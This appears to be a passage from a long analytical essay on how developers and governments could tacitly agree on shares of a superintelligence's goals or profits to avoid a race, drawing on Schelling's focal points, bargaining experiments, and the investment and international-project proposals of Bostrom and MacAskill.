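Equality between states usually means equal standing and equal votes, and even its defenders tend to drop it when there is money to divide. Rawls expects returns to follow contributions. Pogge, who rejects most of Rawls's view of global justice, would pay poor governments according to their population and income per head. A government guessing how its rivals would divide votes might well think of one each, as in the General Assembly. If it had to guess how they would divide income, population, need or investment would come to mind at least as readily as equal shares. There is no precedent for dividing weight in an AI's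 goals. Governments might treat that weight like a vote, because it helps decide what happens to everyone, or like a return on investment, because somebody paid to build the system.

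## The case for shares to those who build it, equal per developer or by stake

A division meant to prevent a race has to satisfy whoever could start one. If only developers can build a superintelligence, only their restraint matters, and they are the parties to the tacit bargain. The two players in Schelling's $100 game likewise split the money between themselves and had no reason to consider the size of each other's families.

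### One share for each developer

Suppose three developers are equally likely to win, and each can either race or hold back. Swapping their names would not change the game, so a division based only on the game has to treat them alike and give each a third. To arrive at equal shares per person or per nation, they would need something from outside the game, such as a census or the list of UN members, and each would have to guess that the others were using the same thing.

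Equal shares per developer also give each of the three a reason not to race. If racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a catastrophe is valued at zero, as in the earlier calculation, each developer can expect 0.85 / 3 = 28.3 percent of the prize from racing and 33.3 percent from an equal split. The split is better for any number of evenly matched developers, because only racing carries the risk. Equal shares per person would leave each company's staff and owners with almost nothing.

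In the four-nation example, both host nations prefer this rule to the other two. C and D get nothing, which is hard on them, but their anger doesn't start a race if they can neither build a superintelligence nor obstruct one.

The moral case for the rule is poor. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a blog post about what values an AI should have, argues against building AI that simply does what certain people ask. It says this would in practice lock in a "small lab-elite oligarchy" or a government clique, and that people who reach such positions tend to be ambitious and power-seeking. Three such groups might restrain one another better than one would, but everyone else would still depend on their goodwill.

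### Which developers count

Equal shares per developer need a list of developers, and nobody keeps an official one. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (June 2025) discussed six American companies: Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI. By late 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The consumers who sued over the AI slowdown also named SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the American leaders.

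Each developer would get 33.3 percent if three qualified, 25 percent if four did and 16.7 percent if six did. All three counts leave out China, the rival American officials cite as their reason for not pausing. Adding one Chinese developer to the list of four would give each company 20 percent, and the American companies 80 percent between them. Beijing would probably not consider that equal, and it could increase China's share by getting more Chinese companies onto the list or having one of them split in two.

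If each developer gets an equal share, a cut-off for which companies count is hard to avoid. Without one, a start-up that says it is building superintelligence gets as much as the leader, even if its chance of winning is 1 percent. If only companies with a serious chance count, somebody has to judge those chances. This is difficult even for a rival, which can't tell from public products exactly how far behind it is, because the leading companies have stronger models than those they have released.

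### Outsiders, governments and unequal leads

Outsiders can obstruct a project even if they can't build one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats that other countries could make against an American project. Countries that make essential chip equipment could stop supplying the United States, or supply China instead. Others could ban their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets to it, or attack data centres. Several countries could also start a joint project, as European countries did with Airbus to avoid depending on Boeing. Forethought concedes that many of these threats sound unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they think they are about to lose all their power.

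A country that can only cause delay seems to need less compensation than a developer that could win, but accepting this means giving up equal shares per developer. The argument for equal shares was that the parties are those whose restraint is needed. The Dutch government could hold back the machines for making advanced chips, so by that test it is a party too, and its share would depend on how much delay it could cause.

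Developers also answer to states. Bostrom notes that the US government can block an AI company from deploying a product, vet its technical staff, make it prioritize government orders and limit foreign ownership. If the government can order every American developer to stop, those developers are arguably a single player in the race with China, and an equal division would give each side half.

The same point undermines the agreement between A and B. If A's government directs both of A's developers, B can count two players and claim 50 percent, while A can count three developers and claim 66.7 percent. Their claims add up to 116.7 percent, so in a demand game both get nothing. A and B both prefer equal shares per developer to equal shares per person or per nation, but each has a reason to count developers differently.

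Companies are more than branches of the state, though. Bostrom argues that regulation is too slow to manage an AI that is improving very quickly, so a lot would depend on the judgement of whoever held the key positions at the time. He also notes that, as far as the public knew in 2025, no national government was running a leading project itself. A government may be able to stop a company but not replace it. In that case both need to show restraint, and they are so different that it is no longer obvious what "one share each" means.

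Unequal leads are a third difficulty. With three developers and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a developer that puts its chance of winning above 39 percent (0.333 / 0.85) can expect more from racing than from a third of the prize. That threshold is only six percentage points above a one-in-three chance, and the heads of leading companies probably rate their own prospects highly.

A defender of equal shares can answer that the lead changes, much of the relevant information is secret, and rivals who can't agree on who is ahead might settle for equality. This works if each developer is unsure of its own position, but not if one knows from its unreleased models that it is well ahead, and that developer's restraint matters most.

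### Five weightings and the incentive to defect

Once leads and leverage matter, shares in proportion to them look more natural than equal shares. A commenter made a similar case against Yudkowsky under the Arbital page on CEV. Yudkowsky had argued that Alice has no moral argument for favouring her own volition over Bob's. The commenter replied that people could still argue about how to weight everybody, and gave his characters five positions:

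| | Proposed weighting |
|---|---|
| Alice | Equal weight for each living person |
| Bob | Equal weight for every creature whose volition an AI could plausibly extrapolate |
| Carol, who is rich | Weight according to current influence in the world |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Equal weight for every human who has ever lived |
| Evelyn, who has many children | Weight for the people who would have existed in future generations |

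The commenter called these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and didn't think any was "a strong Schelling point". Alice, Bob and Dennis all want equal weights, so the list is a weaker objection to equality than it first appears. They disagree only about whom to count, but that is enough to stop them from coordinating.

The commenter also argues that if the purpose of CEV is to keep people from fighting over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weight for everyone would give the people best placed to cause trouble a reason to defect, because it drastically reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

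A rule designed only to prevent defection would divide shares differently from Carol's rule. A landowner may have great influence in the world but no way to build or obstruct a superintelligence. Carol's rule would give the landowner a large share, while the defection rule would give very little. The opposite might be true for an engineer who could leave with a developer's most important secrets.

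The commenter also asked what someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow should do to avoid being a jerk. The dictator could redistribute all resources equally among the living or leave everything as it is, and people would have justified objections to either choice. Existing holdings, like equal shares, are a focal point. An investor who owns part of an AI company may see equal shares per person as confiscation, while someone who owns nothing may see them as the neutral place to start.

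People might still quarrel over shares even if a superintelligence created enormous wealth. The commenter accepted that such wealth could satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but pointed out that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and that what they want uses up resources. Bostrom makes a related point about personal wealth. Ten solar systems would satisfy most of one person's wants, but some people want more than their rivals have, and a promise of solar systems may not sound realistic enough to calm anyone beforehand.

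In a short reply, Yudkowsky doubted that his answer would satisfy the commenter and referred to two sections he had added to the page. The first defends including everyone alive. The second would let the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, reject a result they found too horrible. This veto would protect contributors from disaster, but it doesn't give an ambitious investor who wants more influence a reason to accept a one-eight-billionth share.

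### How much is enough

The simple model of a race gives an exact form of the commenter's condition. A developer with probability *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe expects (1 − *c*)*p* of the prize from racing, where *c* is the risk of catastrophe. It has no incentive to race if its share is at least that large. Because the developers' chances add up to 1, the shares they need add up to 1 − *c*. A 15 percent risk therefore leaves 15 percent of the prize to spare, however many developers there are and however unequal their chances.

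Take three developers with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent. All the figures below are percentages of the prize.

| | Leader | Second | Third | Everyone else | Who would rather race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected from racing** | 42.5 | 25.5 | 17 | 0 | |
| **Equal shares** | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | The leader |
| **Shares by chance of winning** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | Nobody |
| **Racing value plus a third of the spare 15** | 47.5 | 30.5 | 22 | 0 | Nobody |
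| **Racing value, with the spare 15 for everyone else** | 42.5 | 25.5 | 17 | 15 | Nobody, but only just |

The condition rules out equal shares here, but the last three rows all meet it, and so do countless divisions in between. You could even call the row that splits the spare 15 percent three ways equal, since each developer gains the same amount from avoiding the race. With so many options, rivals who can't talk would struggle to settle on a division just by giving each developer enough, though that is a good test of one already proposed.

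They would also need to agree on each developer's chance of winning. If each of the three thinks it has a 45 percent chance, each will want at least 38.25 percent, and no division can satisfy them all. More generally, the method fails once the chances they give themselves add up to more than 1 / 0.85, or about 118 percent.

Shares that follow progress also reward racing before the division. If rivals expect shares to follow computing power, each has a reason to build more data centres first. Equal shares per developer avoid this among companies already on the list, because a company that doubles its computing power still gets one share. But they encourage new companies to join the race.

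### Letting people buy shares

In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under a government's rules, and people around the world can invest in them. The model doesn't set the shares in advance. He thinks the present situation already resembles this, and he wants to bring it closer to the model and resist changes such as nationalisation.

In his most detailed example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares to individuals, investment funds and governments, including governments that might otherwise be America's rivals. The company might cap any one country's holding at, say, 20 percent. The US government could help AGI Corp stay ahead by restricting its competitors' access to chips, or by waiving antitrust law so that AGI Corp can buy those competitors. The government would also promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell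 their shares.

In this scheme, a shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the profits. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, all of which pay profits. A Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate Class C to "key parties" as founders' shares. If the company issued 90 Class A shares, 9 of Class B and 1 of Class C, the holder of the Class C share would receive 1 percent of the profits but control the company with 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or 85 percent.

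Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. A project owned by the US government would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would have none.

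The comparison is partly fair, but it makes Bostrom's model look more equal than it would be. The figure for stocks covers the whole market, while founders and early investors own much of the leading AI companies, and he notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Shares with 1,000 votes each would make control even more unequal. An equal share for every person would score 0, though he would reply that the people now in power won't agree to it.

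He makes similar comparisons with three other models, each named after a historical project:

| Model | Who would take part | Bostrom's main comparison with open investment |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The US government | Excludes nearly everyone else and concentrates power |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Several governments, perhaps all | Could be fairer than a US project, but slow to set up and hard to keep secure |
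| Intelsat | Governments, with votes largely by investment | Closest to his model and perhaps more legitimate, but needs a treaty and public money |

The security problem is that an international project would employ people from many countries, any of whom might steal a model before it was safe. Private investors are meant to protect against a different danger, that the host government seizes everything. Powerful Americans and foreigners who own part of the company would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom also suggests giving a group of countries one cryptographic key each, so that two thirds of them together could shut down the data centres if the US government broke its promises. Although investors would buy their shares in this scheme, these countries would share the veto equally.

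Giving profits to shareholders is an obvious rule, because companies on every stock exchange follow it. A Chinese developer can predict without any talks that OpenAI's profits will go to OpenAI's owners. But that gives it no reason to slow down unless it or its government owns a stake. To buy one, it needs a seller and permission, and an American review committee can block foreign investors or restrict their votes. The cap on each country's stake, the voting rights of each share class and the promise not to expropriate anyone would all have to be negotiated, or set by an American decision that others had reason to trust.

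Bostrom says the chance to own shares is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, although it might make those projects less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, the chance to own shares might then be enough to persuade them. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes.

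### A US majority and a reserve for everyone

William MacAskill's 2026 plan for an international project sets the shares. Governments own the project, hire one or more companies to do the work and agree to ban other frontier training runs. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar had already looked to the satellite consortium, arguing that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for military purposes, as with the Manhattan Project, or scientific ones, as with CERN.

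| Who holds the shares | Percentage |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| Eight other founding members together | 15 |
| Other members, including companies, which buy their shares in stages | 23 |
| All countries in good standing | 10, half of it split equally per country and half by population |

The other founders are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. China could buy in but wouldn't be a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. A country that trains frontier models without permission or attacks the members is no longer in good standing, and loses its reserved shares and all AI-related trade.

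Votes follow shares, except that companies get no votes, so the United States, with 52 percent of the shares, can make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 percent, just enough to meet the first requirement. But if companies bought all of the 23 percent and only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States alone would have 52 / 77 = 67.5 percent of the votes. The only remaining check on it would be the need for two thirds of the founders to agree, which the draft treaty attached to the plan omits.

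Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. The 10 percent reserve compensates the others a little. If all 193 UN members were in good standing, Tuvalu would get about 0.03 percent of the shares and India about 0.9 percent. These free shares wouldn't give India a seat on the governing board, which requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

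The plan can also fail the commenter's test. Suppose only the United States and China could win a race, and each cares only about its own share. With a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, they need 85 percent between them for both to prefer the project to a race. If China bought everything on sale, they would have 75 percent plus a small part of the reserve, so at least one would expect more from racing, whatever their chances of winning. Withholding chips from China wouldn't solve this, because it would improve America's chances by as much as it reduced China's. A greater fear of catastrophe could solve it, and so could threats from the other founders if they made a race less attractive to the United States as well.

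No government would arrive at these percentages by guessing what the others would choose. A US majority is easier to anticipate, since America leads in AI and would probably refuse anything less, but 51 percent would provide one as well as 52, and governments would have no reason to expect 15 percent for eight other countries. Instead of relying on tacit coordination, MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition first, negotiate with Washington and then invite everyone else. He presents the details as a first attempt and says they are almost certainly wrong.

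### A deal among the powerful

Both schemes help us picture the ad hoc deal that Habryka's objector predicted. MacAskill's founders get their places through existing alliances and control over chips, and Bostrom's "key parties" might get shares with 1,000 votes each. A real deal would probably be less tidy than either, with special terms for a company whose researchers might leave or a government that controlled a scarce component.

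Such a deal needs talks, though. Without them, a rival that expects the powerful to get more still doesn't know how much it would keep if it lost.

Rivals may be able to negotiate with some parties but not others. The United States can negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands more easily than with China, and a government can bargain with its own developers in ways that might be illegal among the developers themselves. Each side could then divide its own part by an ad hoc deal, while the division between the sides remained unspoken. If there were only two sides, half each would be the obvious guess, but none of the three rules provides for equal shares per bloc.

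## Whether tacit coordination needs a single candidate

Rivals who cannot talk to each other could think of all three equal-share rules, find each one simple and defensible, and still choose different ones. How likely this is depends on how much one rule must stand out from the others before everyone expects everyone else to choose it.

### Prominent and unambiguous

Schelling thought that a focal point needs "some kind of uniqueness" as much as it needs prominence. He gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had the same map but couldn't communicate. They tended to choose a feature that appeared only once, such as the crossroads on a map with many houses or the house on a map with many crossroads. On one map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Even if houses are more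 prominent than crossroads, two people choosing among three houses, none of which stands out, have only a one-in-three chance of picking the same one. People who realise this may look for something that appears only once instead.

Rivals who see three versions of equal shares (per person, per nation or per developer), and can't tell which one the others have in mind, may turn to an arrangement that has only one version, such as the winner keeping everything. That arrangement is also a focal point, but it makes racing attractive.

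Schelling saw a similar pull towards simple answers in ordinary negotiations. Long talks over complicated formulas or ad hoc shares often ended in equal shares, shares proportional to some common magnitude such as national product or population, or shares copied from an earlier negotiation with no logical bearing on the new one. His example is UNRRA, the relief agency the Allies set up during the Second World War. Many formulas for contributions were proposed, and a flat 1 percent of gross national product won. The United States had wanted that formula, so its simplicity may not have been the only reason it won.

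A government would see equal shares per person as shares in proportion to population, so it could arrive at that division through either of two familiar ideas, equality or proportionality. Equal shares per nation or per developer don't have this advantage.

Too much information can also change what stands out. When Schelling added family size, spending habits and other data to his tax problem, most people in both roles chose an equal split instead of one proportional to income. He thought the extra facts had obscured the proportional split, so that only the cruder idea of equality still stood out. The rivals in an AI race also have many facts to consider, including populations, investments, computing power and control of the chip supply, so they too might choose equality. But Schelling's taxpayers split the bill between themselves, so whether equal shares would go to people, nations or developers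 would still depend on who counts as a party.

A party that dislikes the obvious division can create this confusion on purpose. Schelling suggests finding several definitions for every term in dispute. Someone who would lose from equal shares per person could ask whether infants, cryonics patients and copied minds count as people, and someone who would lose from equal shares per nation could ask whether Taiwan counts as a nation. *On the Strategic Use of Focal Points in Bargaining Situations* (Janssen, 2006) suggests future research on the strategic effects of proposing a way to look at the problem.

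### Symmetry as one clue among several

Game theorists have often held that rational players in interchangeable positions, such as three evenly matched developers, must divide equally. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two bargainers in identical positions will share equally because neither would grant the other better terms than it could expect in return. Schelling disagreed in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958).

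He asks us to suppose that two people can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it, and that they readily agree on $80 for one and $20 for the other. The one with $20 correctly expected the other to insist on $80, and the other correctly expected the concession. They might explain that a sign on the blackboard gave those figures and that each was sure the other would go by it. Unless we define rationality to include symmetry, we can't show that either was irrational.

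Schelling agrees that two people need a clue to converge on such a split. To the nearest penny, there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 so that both get something, and they are very unlikely to pick the same one by luck. Equality is a very good clue because only one of those divisions is equal, and in a game with no other details it may be the only clue available. But a sign on the blackboard also singles out one division. Once we admit that clues other than symmetry can lead people to the same division, he writes, we have no prior reason to think symmetry does "99 percent or 1 percent of the job".

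With three developers, symmetry makes a third each a possible focal point, but rational developers don't have to choose it. They could instead use the public list of UN members to coordinate on equal shares per nation.

Schelling adds in a footnote that even within mathematics there are too many kinds of symmetry to settle the matter. The mathematician John Nash had proposed that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had proposed a solution that conflicts with Nash's. Symmetry doesn't settle the choice between the equal rules either. Equal shares per person stay the same if two people swap places, equal shares per nation if two nations do, and equal shares per developer if two developers do.

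Treating the parties alike can leave them all worse off. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two people who each decide whether to claim a valuable object. In his example, a lone claimant gains 99, two claimants fight and lose 1 each, and anyone who defers gets nothing. If both understand that the object belongs to one of them, that person claims it and the other does best by deferring. In the only equilibrium that treats them identically, each claims the object 99 percent of the time and gains nothing on average. Unlike this object, the income from a superintelligence can be divided, but the final say over what the superintelligence does may be harder to split.

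Myerson concludes that a shared idea of justice can guide people who care only about themselves, because each expects the others to act on it. The moral arguments about persons and nations could therefore matter even to selfish rivals. But the rivals would need to share one idea of justice, and Rawls and Pogge have different ones.

### Matching without a conflict of interest

Suppose for now that the parties care only about naming the same rule. If *n* parties choose independently, and each names rule *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that they all match is Σ *p*ᵢⁿ. For two parties and three rules with probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent, this is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445.

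| Probability of naming each rule | Two parties match | Five parties match |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33% | 1.2% |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 44.5% | 7.9% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 81.5% | 59% |

If five parties each name the same rule nine times out of ten, they still fail to agree on it about 41 percent of the time. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares people with AI models using a "coordination index", which measures how often two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. This is essentially the two-party version of the same calculation.

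The formula assumes that all the parties have the same probabilities. A clear favourite helps only if the parties share it. If one party names equal shares per developer 90 percent of the time, another names equal shares per person 90 percent of the time, and each names its other two options 5 percent of the time apiece, they match about 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they chose at random.

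The formula also assumes that each party names whichever rule comes to mind first. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, distinguishes this from naming what you expect the other person to think of. Suppose everyone knows that the three rules come to mind first 40, 35 and 25 percent of the time. Two parties that name their first thought match 34.5 percent of the time, but if they are trying to match, they both name the most common rule and always succeed.

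A very small lead is enough for tacit coordination. Schelling told people that Robinson had won 29 votes on a first ballot, Jones 28, and three others fewer, and that on the second ballot they would be rewarded only for voting with the majority. Of 22 people, 20 voted for Robinson. He then changed the first ballot to a tie at 28 between Robinson and Jones, expecting this to make coordination harder, but 16 of 18 people chose Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier on the list.

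Parties with no conflict of interest need only a commonly known ranking of the rules to coordinate. Aharon and colleagues note that guaranteeing a unique focal point takes strong assumptions, including that the players judge salience in the same way and break ties by the same conventions. There is no published vote count for the three equal-share rules, and an official in Delhi may rank them differently from an engineer in San Francisco.

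### What each party notices

The economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory to deal with differences like these. A player's frame is the set of attributes the player thinks about when looking at the options. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, explain that people play a game rationally, but perception and other nonrational traits determine which game they play.

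Janssen illustrates the theory with ten wooden blocks. Two players win a prize if they choose the same block. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red ones has a wavy grain that a player might overlook. Everyone sees the colours, so both players can choose yellow and match half the time. A player who notices the grain can choose the wavy block instead, but this works only if the other player has noticed it too. Bacharach calls the chance of that the grain's availability, and the wavy block is the better choice when it is greater than one half. In this theory, the best choice therefore depends on both how rare an option is and how likely others are to see what makes it rare.

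Suppose all the parties think of equal shares and consider three versions (per person, per nation and per developer), but see nothing that singles one out. A party that picks one at random matches a single rival a third of the time. If it notices something that singles out one version, it should name that version. A rival that has also noticed will do the same, and a rival that hasn't will still pick it a third of the time. If the chance that the rival has noticed is one half, they match with a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or two thirds. A division outside the three, such as half each for the American and Chinese sides, is worth naming only if the chance that the rival has thought of it is above one third.

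The theory also describes a failure in which neither party notices any ambiguity. A developer may think only of equal shares per developer while a diplomat thinks only of equal shares per state, so they confidently name different rules. Telling them that there are several equal rules might then help, because each would at least know that it had to guess.

Janssen warns that the theory can explain almost any choice after the fact unless someone measures availability separately. Bacharach and Bernasconi tried to measure it in an experiment, which supported most of the theory's claims. No comparable measurement exists for the governments and companies that would divide a superintelligence, so we can't use the theory to predict which equal rule they would notice first. The theory is more useful for showing that publicity matters. An argument for one rule can make that rule a better guess, even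 if it persuades nobody that the rule is fair, as long as everyone knows the others have heard it.

### Options that nobody can tell apart

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players who want the same thing and face the same coordination problem repeatedly. According to *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996), the earlier paper allows for players who have no common labels for their options. Such players can't treat one option differently from another until something in play distinguishes them. In the first round they have to choose at random, which with three options gives the one-in-three chance in the table's top row.

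More candidates can make coordination easier if the players can see one another's choices and try again. If two players with three options fail to match, each can rule out both first choices. That leaves one option, so they are certain to match in the second round. With two options, ruling out both first choices leaves nothing, so they have to keep choosing at random until they match. This takes 2 rounds on average, compared with 1.67 for three options.

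If D publicly backs equal shares per person and A publicly backs equal shares per developer, the one rule neither has backed is equal shares per nation, which gives each of them 25 percent. If they cared only about agreeing on a rule, both would switch to it. But A would get far less than the 66.7 percent it asked for, and D less than the 40 percent it asked for, so each might repeat its first claim and hope the other moved. If three parties each backed a different rule, there would be no unclaimed rule to switch to.

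Goyal and Janssen's more basic objection is that two players who have just matched on one of two options can keep matching either by both repeating their choices or by both switching. The two plans are equally good, and neither player can know which one the other is following. A single best plan exists for three options but generally not for other numbers, so the players face the original problem again when choosing a plan. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) calls this a "meta-coordination problem". Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, define focal points partly by "some meta-norm" that players bring from outside the particular game.

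On this account, tacit coordination requires something unique, but it needn't be the division itself. Having three rules for equal shares wouldn't prevent coordination if all the parties shared one habit for choosing among them.

Even a precedent doesn't remove the problem, because the parties have to describe it in the same way. Goyal and Janssen imagine players whose words for the two options swap meanings at a certain date, so that both stick to what they call the same action but their choices stop matching. Something similar could happen if two developers had long expected to take half each and then a third appeared. One might take the precedent to be half for each of the original two, and the other an equal share for every developer.

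Unlike Haller and Crawford's options, the equal rules have names that everybody knows and different histories, and the amount each party gets depends on the rule. Because of these differences, the parties don't have to choose at random, but the difference in amounts gives them a reason to disagree.

### How sure a party has to be

According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, Schelling conjectured that focal points still work when the parties' own interests matter less than their need to coordinate. A simple calculation shows how much more certainty a party needs as its own interests grow.

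Treat everyone else as a single other side, and suppose that only two rules are in play. A party gets a share *a* under its favourite rule and a smaller share *b* under the other. If the two sides name different rules, everybody gets nothing, and a share twice as large is worth twice as much. Let *q* be the probability that the other side names the rule this party likes less. Naming that rule gives the party *qb* on average, and holding out for its favourite gives it (1 − *q*)*a*. It should give way only if

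*q* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In the example with four nations, A gets 66.7 percent under equal shares per developer and 10 percent under equal shares per person. A should accept the per-person rule only if it is at least 87 percent sure that the other side will name that rule. B needs to be only 53 percent sure, because it gets 33.3 percent under the per-developer rule and 30 percent under the per-person rule.

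| Party | Share under the rule it prefers | Share under the other rule | How sure it must be to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 33.3% (per developer) | 30% (per person) | 53% |
| D | 40% (per person) | 25% (per nation) | 62% |
| A | 66.7% (per developer) | 10% (per person) | 87% |
| India | 17.8% (per person) | 0.52% (per nation) | 97% |
| Tuvalu | 0.52% (per nation) | 0.0001% (per person) | 99.98% |

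C and D get nothing under equal shares per developer, so they have no reason to name that rule, even if they are sure the others will. The figures for India and Tuvalu would be less extreme if the first fraction of a percent were worth much more than the rest.

One of Schelling's informal games fits this calculation. Two players had to choose heads or tails without talking. If both chose heads, one got $3 and the other $2; if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. The player who preferred tails needed to be 60 percent sure that the other would choose heads before giving way made sense. Of the 22 people who preferred heads, 16 (73 percent) chose it, so giving way was the right decision, and 15 of the 22 who preferred tails did so. A lead of that size would also be enough for B and D to give way, but not for A.

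A has the most to lose, and the confidence it requires also constrains everyone who needs its agreement. B would accept equal shares per person at 53 percent confidence, but it has to estimate whether A will name that rule. If B thinks that A is only 70 percent sure of the others, B should expect A to hold out and should hold out as well.

Tacit coordination can work with several candidates, but one has to come clearly first in everyone's expectations, and the margin it needs grows with the conflict of interest. One extra vote was enough for Robinson because nobody cared who won. A will accept equal shares per person only if A sees at most a 13 percent chance that the other side will name anything else.

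The assumption that any mismatch leaves everyone with nothing is stricter than Schelling's demand game, where parties still get what they claimed if the claims add up to less than the whole. If everyone else follows one of the two rules, B can claim 30 percent and be certain of getting it, because the total never exceeds 100. B should settle for 30 percent unless it is at least 90 percent sure that the others will follow the per-developer rule. A can be equally certain of getting 10 percent, but 66.7 percent is so much more that A should claim it unless it is at least 85 percent sure that the others will follow the per-person rule.

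The assumption that failure is worth nothing matters more, because A's alternative to a division is a race. With three evenly matched developers and the earlier 15 percent risk of a catastrophe worth zero, A can expect 0.85 × 66.7 = 56.7 percent of the prize from racing. It would therefore reject the 10 percent it gets under the per-person rule, even if it were certain that everyone else would name that rule. It would also reject the 25 percent it gets under equal shares per nation. B can expect 28.3 percent from a race, which raises the confidence it needs for the per-person rule from 53 to 75 percent.

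A would prefer a guaranteed 10 percent share to racing only if it considered catastrophe at least three times as bad as controlling everything would be good. If it fears catastrophe less than that, making equal shares per person more salient can't persuade it not to race.

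## What experiments show when two fair divisions compete

Economists have studied competing forms of equality in small experiments. They give two people something to divide, make sure that more than one division seems equal, and record how often the pair ends up with nothing.

### Equal tickets and equal money

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, but one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. An equal split of 50 tickets each gave them the same chance of winning, but the $20 player could expect $10 on average and the $5 player only $2.50. To equalize their expected winnings at $4 each, the $20 player would take 20 tickets and the $5 player 80.

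The players bargained over tickets because people differ in how much they dislike risk, and in theories of bargaining such as John Nash's, the outcome depends on those differences. A player who can only get a fixed prize or nothing always prefers more tickets, however cautious they are. Nash's theory then predicts that the players will split the tickets 50–50, regardless of what the prizes are or who knows about them.

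The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged messages and proposals until a deadline. If they agreed in time, the experimenters enforced the deal. Otherwise both got nothing. Each player always knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied who also knew the other's. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes where the agreements fell (the $20 player's tickets come first):

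| Who knew both prizes | Most common agreements |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 50–50 |
| Only the $20 player | 50–50 |
| Only the $5 player | 50–50 and 20–80 |
| Both players | 50–50 and 20–80 |

Equal money became a serious candidate only when the $5 player, who stood to gain from it, knew both prizes. According to Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, the average agreement then moved more than halfway towards 20–80. The $20 players seem to have understood this risk, because when both players knew that only the $20 player had been told both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one. Many $5 players complained in their messages of unfair treatment, but most settled for 50–50, the only equal division that both players could work out.

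But players did not always equalise a quantity just because they knew it. In an earlier experiment by Roth and two colleagues, the prizes were in chips, which players could exchange for money afterwards. Some pairs knew each other's prizes in chips but not what the other's chips were worth. They could have equalised their expected chips, but *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that they tended to split the tickets equally. A later review by Isoni and colleagues reports the opposite, but Roth helped run the experiment and Crawford's account agrees with his.

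Crawford concludes that players ranked equal money first, then equal tickets, then equal chips, and used the highest-ranked one that their shared knowledge allowed. Schelling's tax problem is an informal example of the same sensitivity to what people know, because extra facts about the taxpayers brought people back to an equal split.

If governments and developers behave like the players in these experiments, rules that depend on secret information will have trouble competing. Anyone can look up a country's population or count the members of the UN, but a developer's chance of winning depends partly on models it has not released. A player with a $20 prize could keep equal money from being considered by hiding the prize, but India's rivals can't hide India's population. The need for public information therefore weakens the case for shares based on chance of winning, but not the case for equal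 shares per person or per nation. No experiment has ranked those two.

In Roth's experiments, between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the condition. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one kind of equality, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. The 33 percent rate came from pairs in which only the $5 player knew both prizes, but didn't know that the $20 player lacked this information. Roth explains that a $20 player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell this doubt from a bluff.

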